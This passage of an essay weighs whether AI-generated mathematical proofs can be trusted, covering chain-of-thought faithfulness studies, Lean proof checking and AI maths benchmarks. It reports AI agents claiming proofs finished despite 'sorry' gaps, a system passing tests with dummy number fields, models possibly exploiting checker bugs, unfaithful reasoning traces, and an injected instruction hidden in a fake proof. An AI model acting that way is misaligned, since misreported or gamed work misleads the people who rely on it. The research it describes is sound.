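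A permanently alien concept would also be hard to distinguish from one that people had not learned yet. Someone who had never met Fourier analysis could have found the five frequencies in the modular-addition network, removed them and watched its performance collapse without understanding what they were for. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English has one. English speakers can learn the distinction, and mathematicians spend much of their careers learning and inventing new distinctions. A failure to interpret a pattern today is therefore weak evidence that nobody ever will.

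Progress in reading neurons since 2023 gives some reason for optimism, but interpretability will catch up only if it improves faster than the models change. Larger models use more neurons for each token, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Repeating the Texas and California experiment on a proof would be a good test. Researchers could take an open model and a theorem with two well-known proofs, one by induction and one by counting, and try to predict from the model's internal activity which proof it was about to write. They could then try to switch it to the other proof by changing only the features they believed were responsible. If they succeeded reliably on new problems, they would have recovered the reasons for at least one mathematical decision from the model's weights.

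## Whether the model's written reasoning explains its proof

Many open-weight models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading that text seems an easier way to learn how a model found a proof than tracing its neurons. If the text is an accurate account, step 4 of the sceptical argument, that an open model's reasoning stays unexplained, is false.

### How training shapes a trace

Everything a model writes becomes part of its input, so it can put an intermediate result in its trace and use it pages later. Hard problems seem to require this. Gwern Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2026 estimate by Woodruff and others that leading models solve three-minute problems only about half the time if they cannot write out their reasoning.

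The technique of having models write out their reasoning began in 2022 as a prompting trick, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Language models did better at simple mathematics when users asked them to "think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained models to do this without being asked.

Developers often train models without assessing the content of the trace. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, explain that DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model only for correct answers in the right format, and that the developers of Kimi K1.5 did much the same. Developers can reward individual steps instead, but neither of these two did. Rewarding answers rather than steps favours any text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the text is a sound argument or an accurate account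 of the computation. Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and New York University, told Quanta Magazine that such training probably gives models no incentive to write faithful traces.

The model's written reasoning may not need to mean anything. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. Every extra token lets the network do more computation, even if a reader learns nothing from it.

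### Raw traces and summaries

Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can see its whole trace. OpenAI has withheld its models' raw traces from the public since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. When OpenAI introduced o1, it said it hid the traces partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly to give users a better experience. It also wanted to monitor the raw traces for misbehaviour, and feared that training a model to write presentable traces would make them less revealing.

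In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture with an "abridged version" of the model's trace. Quanta Magazine reports that two experts had rewritten that version with the help of Codex, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine, "We have released the chain of thought." Leech and colleagues complain that the company also wrongly describes the ten summaries in its October release as reasoning traces.

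A summary of a model's reasoning trace can leave out repetition, abandoned ideas and the time the model spent on each. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders also have few ways to check whether a summary matches the original trace. Publishing the weights alone would not recover that trace, because a rerun would probably produce a different one, so a company would have to publish the raw trace as well. Even then, readers would not know whether the trace matched what happened inside the network.

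### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, before companies trained models to reason at length. In some of their tests, the prompt contained worked examples whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

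In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models:

1. They asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer.
2. They asked it again with a hint that pointed to one option, for example a tag that appeared to come from the answer key.
3. They selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

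*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model and anyone can read its traces in full, but in most of these cases its trace did not mention the hint. Further training that rewarded correct answers made acknowledgement slightly more common, and then the improvement levelled off.

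Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For Olmo 3.1, a fully open model with 32 billion weights, the share was 81.0%. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

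DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for counting them as acknowledged, and DeepSeek may also have updated the model. Changing only how the traces were judged moved the average across all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the experiment, but R1 often failed to mention the hint in both experiments.

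Models also acknowledged some kinds of hints more often than others. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own previous answer only 35.5%.

Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rough keyword search. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. If the same holds for proofs, a borrowed idea is much more likely to appear in the raw trace than in the finished proof, but a model could still borrow an idea without mentioning it in the trace.

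Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports this in DeepSeek-R1's answers to 5.3% of the pairs of related questions tested. A later version, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gives a rate of 0.37% for R1. It also describes models that skipped crucial steps in difficult mathematics problems and still got the right answer.

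### Right answers with invalid working

In mathematics, researchers can also check whether the written steps justify the answer. Puduppully and colleagues used computer-generated word problems for which a program can check every step. In one, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut) and 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, a model should add 18 to the number of glands. If it adds 18 to the number of manatees instead, its argument is invalid but its total is still correct, because both numbers are 21.

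They trained small models of 124 million weights each on problems that took up to 15 operations. A model trained only on correct working almost always gave valid working on problems of this length. On problems with 23 operations, it got 58.0% of the answers right, but 31.6% of those right answers came with invalid working. More than half of the invalid traces contained no mistake in arithmetic or format, so a quick reader could easily miss that they were invalid. Some of the right answers may have been lucky, since a model that always answered 0 would have been right about 15% of the time.

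They also trained models on bad working. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Working in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| About a tenth of it scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| Copied from an unrelated problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |

The models in the last two rows never produced a valid trace. The one trained on unrelated working still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, so it must have done those calculations inside the network. It solved most problems of five to seven operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. The model trained on lightly scrambled working did about as well as the one trained on correct working, even on the hardest problems, so its traces evidently helped it even though a reader could not accept them as arguments.

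Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning, and that they did not test whether traces match the internal computation. Their models were also tiny. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a model rewarded only for correct final answers. The model made four attempts at each of 500 new logic problems, and in 89.4% of the correct attempts, the answer followed from statements the model had already established.

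A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, even when the reasoning is valid. Claude explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one the network had used. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that examined models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning. Quanta Magazine reports a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

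A trace is therefore unreliable evidence of what caused an answer, though researchers may be able to make it more reliable. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) cites training methods that make a model's answer depend more on its written steps, and urges researchers to test traces before using them as evidence.

### What mathematicians learned from one trace

Mathematicians can learn from a model's written reasoning without treating it as an account of what caused the model to produce its proof. Several of the nine mathematicians who checked the proof discuss the model's reasoning in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

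One passage they quote bears directly on why the model turned to number theory. It begins from the fact that the best arrangements of points can always have algebraic coordinates, meaning solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. The degrees of those equations may be enormous, and the passage suggests that this could be a source of counterexamples. It ends, "Number fields deserve a closer look." (Number fields are systems of numbers made by adding such solutions to the fractions.)

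A mathematician can follow this reason and try it on other problems, but it may not be what made the model change direction. Number theory could already have been active inside the network when the model wrote the reason, as "rabbit" was before Claude began the second line of its couplet.

Arul Shankar noticed that most of the trace was about building a counterexample, although experts widely believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. This is useful to know because Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample too. He had thought of using number fields of increasing degree, which turned out to be central to the proof, but this seemed "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

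The trace also gave clues about whose work deserved credit. Victor Wang thought the model had probably used work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Melanie Matchett Wood criticised the model's paper for not properly citing closely related ideas.

But the trace did not explain every choice. The proof needs an infinite tower of number fields, and the model used one whose degrees are powers of 3. Alon and colleagues found powers of 2 somewhat simpler and call the model's reason for its choice unclear, although one line of the trace mentions possible "nuisances" with powers of 2. Timothy Gowers saw no obvious sign in the trace that the model searched less efficiently than people do, but said that much more "actual thought" might lie behind each written step.

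Other mathematicians cannot check observations such as Shankar's about how the model divided its effort, because only the rewritten version is public. Editors who cut repetitive or failed attempts would change how that effort appears to be divided, even if every remaining sentence were accurate.

### What is lost when only the proof survives

In November 2025, Terence Tao explained the value of such records in *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a Lean forum thread about AI-written proofs. Mathematicians looking for a proof try different strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from the ones that fail. Most of the benefit goes to them, but some reaches readers through the way they write the proof, including its notation and the order of its parts. A machine-generated proof can be correct and still lack what Tao called the "penumbra of additional insight and understanding".

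Eric Vergo replied that AI systems could keep better records than people, who forget and erase their chalkboards, because software can store every attempt and error message. Tao agreed that this matched recent experience with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly generates and tests programs. The intermediate attempts, and the changes researchers made to the prompts in response, were "in some ways more interesting than the final results", even when those results beat the published ones. Tao suggested that mathematicians start sharing their prompts and conversations with AI.

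Others in the thread did not want to publish everything. Timothy Chow observed that ordinary papers leave out most failed approaches, and that including them all would make papers harder to understand. Niels Voss compared publishing every conversation with a language model to publishing one's search history. Both objections apply more strongly to putting this material in the paper than to storing it in a separate archive.

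### How much of the search a trace can show

The model disproved the unit-distance conjecture in one attempt, so its raw trace would record nearly the whole search. Readers could see which ideas it tried, in what order, and how much it wrote about each.

A raw record of the Navier–Stokes search would be far too long to read in full, but people could search it for the first message that proposed a shrinking vortex and work back through the messages that led to it. They would probably need AI summaries to navigate the record, but they could check those summaries against the original text. Some of that text might be hard to understand. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* discusses a trace from OpenAI's o3 that contains phrases such as "synergy customizing illusions".

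Publishing raw traces could therefore make a search much less opaque, especially a short one, but it would do less to explain the model. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that when a trained network searches for a proof and a program checks the result, the preferences that guide the search remain in the weights.

A trace gives researchers something specific to test. Lanham and others cut Claude models' traces short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answers varied greatly with the task. With the weights and raw trace of the unit-distance model, researchers could remove the passage about number fields and let the model continue. If it usually used number fields anyway, the passage was probably not the reason it did so, and researchers would have to look for the reason inside the network.

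## Checking a formal proof without explaining the model

A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its axioms without any information about the model that wrote the proof. The last step of the sceptical argument, from an unexplained model to an unverified proof, therefore fails for formal proofs. Readers still have to check that the theorem proved is the one intended.

### What a checker guarantees

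A proof checker takes a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, and accepts or rejects *p*. The checker is sound if it accepts only correct derivations. So if a sound checker accepts *p* as a proof of *T*, *T* follows from the axioms. This guarantee is the same whether *p* was written by a professor, a language model or a program that generates random text.

The core of the earlier example, that two even numbers add up to an even number, looks like this in Lean:

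```lean
theorem even_add (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if *m* is 2*a* and *n* is 2*b*, then *m* + *n* is 2(*a* + *b*). The labels `hm` and `hn` refer to the two assumptions.

The last line is an instruction for producing a proof. `rw` is a small program that rewrites equations. It replaces *m* with 2*a* and *n* with 2*b*, then uses the distributive law (`Nat.mul_add`) to expand 2(*a* + *b*), which leaves 2*a* + 2*b* on both sides. As it works, it writes a much more detailed proof in Lean's core language. Lean's kernel then checks the detailed version:

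1. It looks up the distributive law, which it has already checked: *x*(*y* + *z*) = *xy* + *xz* for all natural numbers.
2. The proof applies this law to 2, *a* and *b*. The kernel confirms that all three are natural numbers and substitutes them, which gives 2(*a* + *b*) = 2*a* + 2*b*.
3. It checks the replacements of *m* and *n* in the same way, confirming that `hm` and `hn` are the equations that the proof needs.
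4. It works out what the whole proof establishes and compares this with the statement at the top. They match, so it accepts the proof.

If the statement had been *m* + *n* = 2*ab*, the comparison would have failed. The kernel checks the proof that `rw` produces, so a bug in `rw` could make a good proof fail but could not get a false theorem accepted. The same is true of a language model that writes Lean, although it is far larger than `rw` and nobody can explain how it works.

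Mathematicians used Lean to check proofs before AI systems could write research proofs. Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) describes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to find out whether a proof was correct. Volunteers finished it in July 2022. Lee also points out that a checker establishes a statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions the proof uses.

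### Knowledge from a proof nobody can read

Duede and Davey ask what kind of knowledge a checker provides. Philosophers traditionally regard mathematical knowledge as a priori, meaning based on reasoning rather than observation or experiment. In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour theorem was an exception. Nobody can survey the computer's work, so people who believe the theorem rely on the empirical claim that carefully written programs are reliable.

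Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who defended the opposite view in 1998. A mathematician who remembers, halfway through a proof, that she has already proved a lemma can use it without first testing her memory or citing that memory as evidence in her paper. Burge calls memory a rational resource, which people may trust unless they have a reason to doubt it. Appel and Haken's program is also a rational resource, because they understood exactly how it carried out their reasoning, whereas a thermometer is not, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning.

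A neural network that merely reported that all 1,834 cases were fine would not qualify. Its good record would justify only an inductive belief, like trusting a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Duede and Davey's solution is to attach a second program:

1. An opaque model stores a proof of *X* as a series of explicit steps.
2. A proof checker goes through the steps as a person would. At any moment someone could say which inference it was checking, and against which rule.
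3. Because people understand the reasoning that the checker carries out, its verdict gives them a priori knowledge that a correct proof of *X* exists.
4. If a correct proof of *X* exists, then *X* is true.

People can therefore know *X* a priori without understanding either the model or the proof.

Some results can be checked without a formal proof. Duede and Davey mention a language model that helped find a large "cap set". Here, a cap set is a collection of lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The new set had 512 lists, and the previous record was 496. For any two lists, only one possible third list would break the rule, so someone can check the set by going through its 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third list is never in the set.

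Someone who agrees with Tymoczko can reject line 3 and still consider a checked theorem as well established as the four colour theorem, which almost all mathematicians accept. A more serious limitation is that the argument assumes *X*. The checker verifies a proof of a formal statement, and a person still has to know what that statement means.

### The rule-following objection

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg argue that neither computers nor people can turn a model's output into proper mathematical justification by checking it. They were writing in 2025, but they intend the argument to hold however reliable models become.

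A model learns from a finite set of examples, and many different rules fit any such set. Tanswell and Berg borrow the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition until the total exceeds some enormous number. We cannot tell from a model's past answers whether it has learned plus or quus. It might also treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it uses 5.

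Like models, people learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg think people still have good reason to trust one another's concepts, because they share biology, culture and long experience of agreeing, whereas models already make strange and unpredictable errors. They compare trusting a model's proofs to using the Miller–Rabin test, which can make it as probable as anyone likes that a number is prime but can't prove it.

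They do not think a proof checker solves the problem, because a language model first has to translate the informal proof into a formal language. The checker may reject the translation of a correct proof. It may also accept a translation in which the model has made the theorem trivial, added an axiom or used circular reasoning. Someone could even cheat by hiding an instruction in a fake proof, telling the model to output a formal proof of an easier theorem.

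People could check the translation, but they are bad at noticing rare mistakes in long texts that are usually right. Tanswell and Berg call someone who does this job a "reverse centaur", Cory Doctorow's term for a person who assists a machine instead of being assisted by it.

The quus problem does not arise inside a formal proof. Lean defines addition for natural numbers, and the same definition applies on line 1,389 as on every other line. If a step depends on 2 + 2 being 5, the proof has to establish that. The kernel computes 2 + 2 from the definition, gets 4, and rejects the step. A deviant concept could remain only in the theorem's statement or in the definitions it relies on.

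The comparison with the Miller–Rabin test is also misleading for formal proofs. The test can occasionally pass a number that is not prime even when it runs perfectly, whereas a sound checker that runs perfectly never accepts an invalid proof. The computer could malfunction, but Tanswell and Berg themselves say that the mere possibility of error does not rule out mathematical justification.

*Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, notes that a checker's acceptance of a formal proof does not establish that the proof follows a given text. But a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true does not need the formal proof to match the prose one. If a model mistranslated the prose but still produced a valid proof of the right statement, the theorem is proved.

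This leaves people much less to check than Tanswell and Berg suggest. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page paper that limits where the zeros of the zeta function can lie. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. A number theorist can read nine lines with full attention. The worry about vigilance is more serious when a statement depends on hundreds of lines of new definitions.

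### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose an AI system reports that it has proved the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Its Lean file contains this:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  p > 1 ∧ ∀ d : Nat, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d ∣ p

theorem twin_primes (N : Nat) :
    ∃ p, p > N ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) :=
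  ⟨N + 2, by omega,
    ⟨by omega, fun _ h => Or.inr h⟩,
    ⟨by omega, fun _ h => Or.inr h⟩⟩
```

The theorem is meant to state that for every number *N*, there is a larger *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. One symbol in the definition of a prime is wrong, though the theorem itself looks right. A prime is a number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, so the definition should end with `d = p` instead of `d ∣ p`, which means "*d* divides *p*".

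The condition now requires every divisor of *p* to be either 1 or a divisor of *p*. This is true of every number, so every number above 1, including 4, counts as prime. The proof uses *p* = *N* + 2, and Lean correctly accepts it because the theorem is true of "primes" in this sense.

A reader could guard against a faulty definition of a prime by insisting on Mathlib's own, which many other theorems depend on. They could also test the new definition on easy cases, where a proof that 4 is prime would expose the mistake. Studying the weights of the model that wrote the file would be a much less direct way to find it.

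Some projects limit how much people must read. OpenAI's August 2026 *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped formalise the proofs and that they take responsibility for their correctness. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the release lists twelve main statements with their locations and axioms, so a reader can check the translation without reading 249 pages. The release labels the statements "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

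Other papers report where their formal statements are weaker than their written claims. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table comparing its results with what Lean checked. The main theorem is formalised as stated, but for one corollary Lean checked only a single example, while the paper claims the result for all large sizes. A reader who saw only that the work was "formalised in Lean" could easily assume that Lean had checked both in full.

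### Hidden assumptions and placeholders

Lean lets people leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, which makes it accept the step for now. This is useful for drafts, but an AI system may report a proof as finished when it still contains gaps. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports that this happened in early experiments, and that agents also proved a statement that did not mean what the source paper meant. In response, the project was rebuilt in an environment the agents could not reach, and the target statements were fixed in place for people to review before the agents started on the proofs.

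A reader can look for gaps with the command `#print axioms`. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) explains that this command lists every axiom a theorem ultimately relies on. A standard proof uses no axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any remaining `sorry` or added axiom appears as an extra entry.

Adding axioms can be a reasonable temporary measure. *Small undecidable groups and unrecognizable 4-manifolds* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise its results. An intermediate version of the proof relied on five extra axioms, which the model later replaced with proofs. The finished version has about 28,000 lines.

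The command lists axioms but not the assumptions in a theorem's statement, such as *A* in "if *A*, then *B*". *A* could be a deep result that nobody has formalised, or even a contradiction, from which any *B* follows. So a clean list of axioms is reassuring only to someone who has also read the statement.

*Second derivatives of $p$-adic $L$-functions and the Shafarevich–Tate group* (2026) handles this problem well. The formal version lists every result it borrows from the literature in one place, with citations, and states them as assumptions in each theorem that uses them. The researchers then constructed an example in which all the assumptions hold, which proves that they are consistent. A second example, in which the assumptions also hold, shows that they do not by themselves force a certain mathematical object to be trivial.

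Placeholder definitions cause a different problem. Someone who wants an AI system to solve *x* + 5 = 0 could define `answer` as the placeholder `sorry` and ask for a proof that `answer + 5 = 0`. The system then has to fill in the definition as well as the proof. *Sage* (2026) objects that the theorem and all the definitions before it should stay fixed while a system looks for a proof. Otherwise, a system asked how large the largest set with some property is could define the answer as "the size of the largest set with this property" and prove it in one line. Asking for a proof that some integer *x* satisfies *x* + 5 = 0 is safer, although a reader may still want to see the number.

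### Formalising the unit-distance disproof

Two teams quickly ran into these problems with OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The proof relies on algebraic number theory that was largely missing from Mathlib in May 2026, and the teams handled the gap differently.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, did not let their AI system assume results as axioms. It could leave a step unfinished only by marking it `sorry`. The system invented a dummy record, called it a number field, and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code and it passed the automatic tests, but it "proves nothing real". Later steps needed properties of actual number fields, which the dummy did not have. The system failed at the same step in round after round and never reached the theorem.

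Alon and colleagues had confirmed that the original disproof was correct, so Tanswell and Berg are right that a failed formalisation does not show that an informal proof is wrong. The dummy number fields are also a good example of what a checker misses, since Lean could not check whether their definition matched the intended meaning of "number field". But although they passed the tests for individual steps, they then blocked the rest of the proof.

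On 28 May 2026, Logical Intelligence, the company behind the AI system Aleph Prover, announced in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* that it had formally verified the result. Park notes that the proof assumes two deep theorems without proving them.

The formal proof assumes two results, which *Beyond the Library* (2026) identifies as a result of Golod and Shafarevich and an estimate by Shafarevich. Mathematicians use them together to show that certain towers of number fields are infinite. The researchers produced their own formalisation, which assumes the same results but has 14,831 lines instead of about 33,000. They also compared the formal wording of both assumptions with the original sources by hand.

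These projects proved that the conjecture is false if the two theorems are true. That is a much better outcome than the dummy number fields, because a reader can see the assumptions and number theorists have accepted both theorems for decades. The main risk is that someone has stated one of the theorems too strongly in Lean, so the comparison by hand was worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues' apparently stricter ban on extra axioms left their system with no acceptable way to use a theorem that Mathlib lacked.

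Another repository, plby's *Erdos90*, contains a formal proof of OpenAI's counterexample, in a model's original version and a version submitted to a collection of Lean problems. A reader can see what the proof assumes by reading the theorem's statement and printing the axioms it depends on.

There is also a formal proof of a weaker result. OpenAI's model showed that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many *n*, a set of *n* points can have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart. A separate one-page argument by Alpöge gives more than *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, for any constant *C* and arbitrarily large *n*. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the gain is smaller, but it still contradicts Erdős's conjecture in its original form. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* contains the Lean version of this argument, which uses only the three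 standard axioms, and a note that the result is weaker than the OpenAI model's.

Both theorems could appear under the headline "unit-distance conjecture disproved in Lean". *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* makes the difference visible by stating the weaker theorem in a short file that depends only on Mathlib and contains no proof. A Lean tool called Comparator then checks that the full project proves exactly that statement, so a person has to read only the short file.

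### Bugs in the checker

The guarantee also depends on the checker being sound, and checkers are programs that people wrote. Tanswell and Berg recall a fault in early Pentium processors that caused errors in some divisions, which a mathematician discovered while generating sets of primes. They also quote Kevin Buzzard's reply to such worries, that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Anyone who suspects the hardware can rerun the check on a different machine.

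Anyone who doubts the checking software can run a different program, such as the independent proof checkers that accepted the Riemann archive. A false theorem would get through only if every checker had a bug that accepted the same bad step. This precaution is more important for AI-written proofs than for human ones, because a company that rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its work could unintentionally train the model to exploit a bug that no person would have come across.

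Outsiders can check a formal proof without the model. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) builds on a theorem of OpenAI's and copies the 70 Lean files that contain its proof. The files were compiled from source instead of relying on saved results, and the kernel then rechecked OpenAI's files, the paper's own files and everything used from Mathlib. The paper also states that one of its corollaries is not formalised, because that corollary takes its numerical bounds from other papers.

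### OpenAI's October 2026 release

OpenAI's release of 6 October is a useful test of how far outsiders can get without a model's weights and with very few of its prompts. Leech and colleagues took stock of it four days later:

| OpenAI's October release | As of 10 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Papers | 722 |
| Open problems covered | 372 |
| Problems that OpenAI said the papers fully solved | 63% |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 |
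| Papers withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |
| Proofs published with their prompts | 10 |

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error caused all three withdrawals by invalidating an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. A proof checker catches this kind of error because a step with the wrong sign does not give the result used in the next step. Errors could also spread elsewhere in the release. One 62-page paper, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results, neither of which had been confirmed by 10 October.

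Leech and colleagues considered the 14 repairs normal for research at this level. They were more cautious about the Lean proofs because nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is quick for the nine-line statement about the zeta function, and an outsider had already replicated that check. Doing the same for about 156 problems across many fields requires many different specialists.

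Mathematicians have since confirmed parts of the release in other ways. The paper on the zeta function proves that none of the function's zeros has a real part above 7/8. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a different company's model produced in November implies the same bound. Another October paper rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of the primes. By early November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians had used publicly available models to find much simpler proofs of that result, one of them three pages long.

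More of the release could soon have formal proofs, because formalisation has become much easier. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes turning a 145-page research paper into 270,000 lines of Lean in about 36 hours. In April, Armstrong did not expect to be formalising his own research papers by the end of the year. Nobody is going to read 270,000 lines, so people checking the result will focus on the statement and definitions.

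### Which risks open weights would reduce

Open weights would do little about the risks that remain after a checker has accepted a proof.

| Risk | Would open weights help? | What helps more |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement or a definition does not match the question | Only indirectly | Short statements, Mathlib's definitions, tests on easy cases and expert readers |
| The proof has a gap or an added axiom | No | Rebuilding it from source and listing its axioms |
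| The theorem assumes an unproved result | No | Reading the full statement and comparing each assumption with its source |
| A placeholder stands in for a real mathematical object | Only indirectly | Reading the definitions and fixing them before the search for a proof begins |
| The checker has a bug | No | Several independently written checkers |
| The computer malfunctions | No | Repeating the check on another machine |

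Open weights would help indirectly, by letting researchers test the model. They could give it hundreds of problems whose correct formal statements they already knew, and count how often it got a statement wrong or invented a placeholder. They would learn how suspicious to be of its work in general, but they would still have to read a particular statement to find out whether it was right.

People checking a proof could also ask the model to formalise the same question several times and compare the results. But a different model would be better, since a model that misunderstands a definition once may misunderstand it again in the same way. If a person had altered the statement after the model wrote it, inspecting the weights would not reveal the change.

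## Judging a proof that has not been formalised

A proof checker can't check a proof that exists only in prose. In OpenAI's October release, about 216 of the 372 problems had no complete Lean proof, so mathematicians have to judge those results by reading them until somebody formalises them. The sceptical argument is strongest here, because few people can check every line of a long proof with equal care, and what they know about its author helps them decide which parts to check most closely.

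### How knowing the author helps

Journals send a paper to referees, experts in its subject who judge whether it is correct and worth publishing. A referee who knows the author's earlier work has some idea of how careful the author is. Confused writing is a warning that the proof may contain mistakes. Referees also know which steps people in their field tend to get wrong, so they can spend their time on those and skim the routine parts.

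These signals can mislead. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to applause in 1993, but a reviewer then found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to fix (Live Science, *'Proof by intimidation'*).

They work even less well for language models, which write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Terence Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". Models also make mistakes in unexpected places. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto describes models that overstate a result from the literature, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, where a reader can easily miss it.

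A new model has no track record either, because "successes are announced and failures are not", as Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote.

### The First Proof tests

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, set out to measure what AI systems can prove. In February 2026, its team published ten lemmas, minor theorems used to prove larger ones, which its members had proved but not yet released. Anyone had a week to try to prove them with AI. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the team's own tests, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct.

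OpenAI used unreleased models with some feedback from mathematicians, and thought six of its ten proofs were probably right. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six, and the count later fell to five. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one of them. Together, the two companies solved as many as eight problems, at least partially.

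Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much people had helped. They therefore ran the second round themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each system had to use publicly available models and attempt all ten new problems within 24 hours, without human help. The developers had to let First Proof publish their code, outputs and logs.

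Thirty specialists met for two days in June to grade the 39 solutions, without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee would trust another expert to fix it without further review.

| System | Main model | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
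| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
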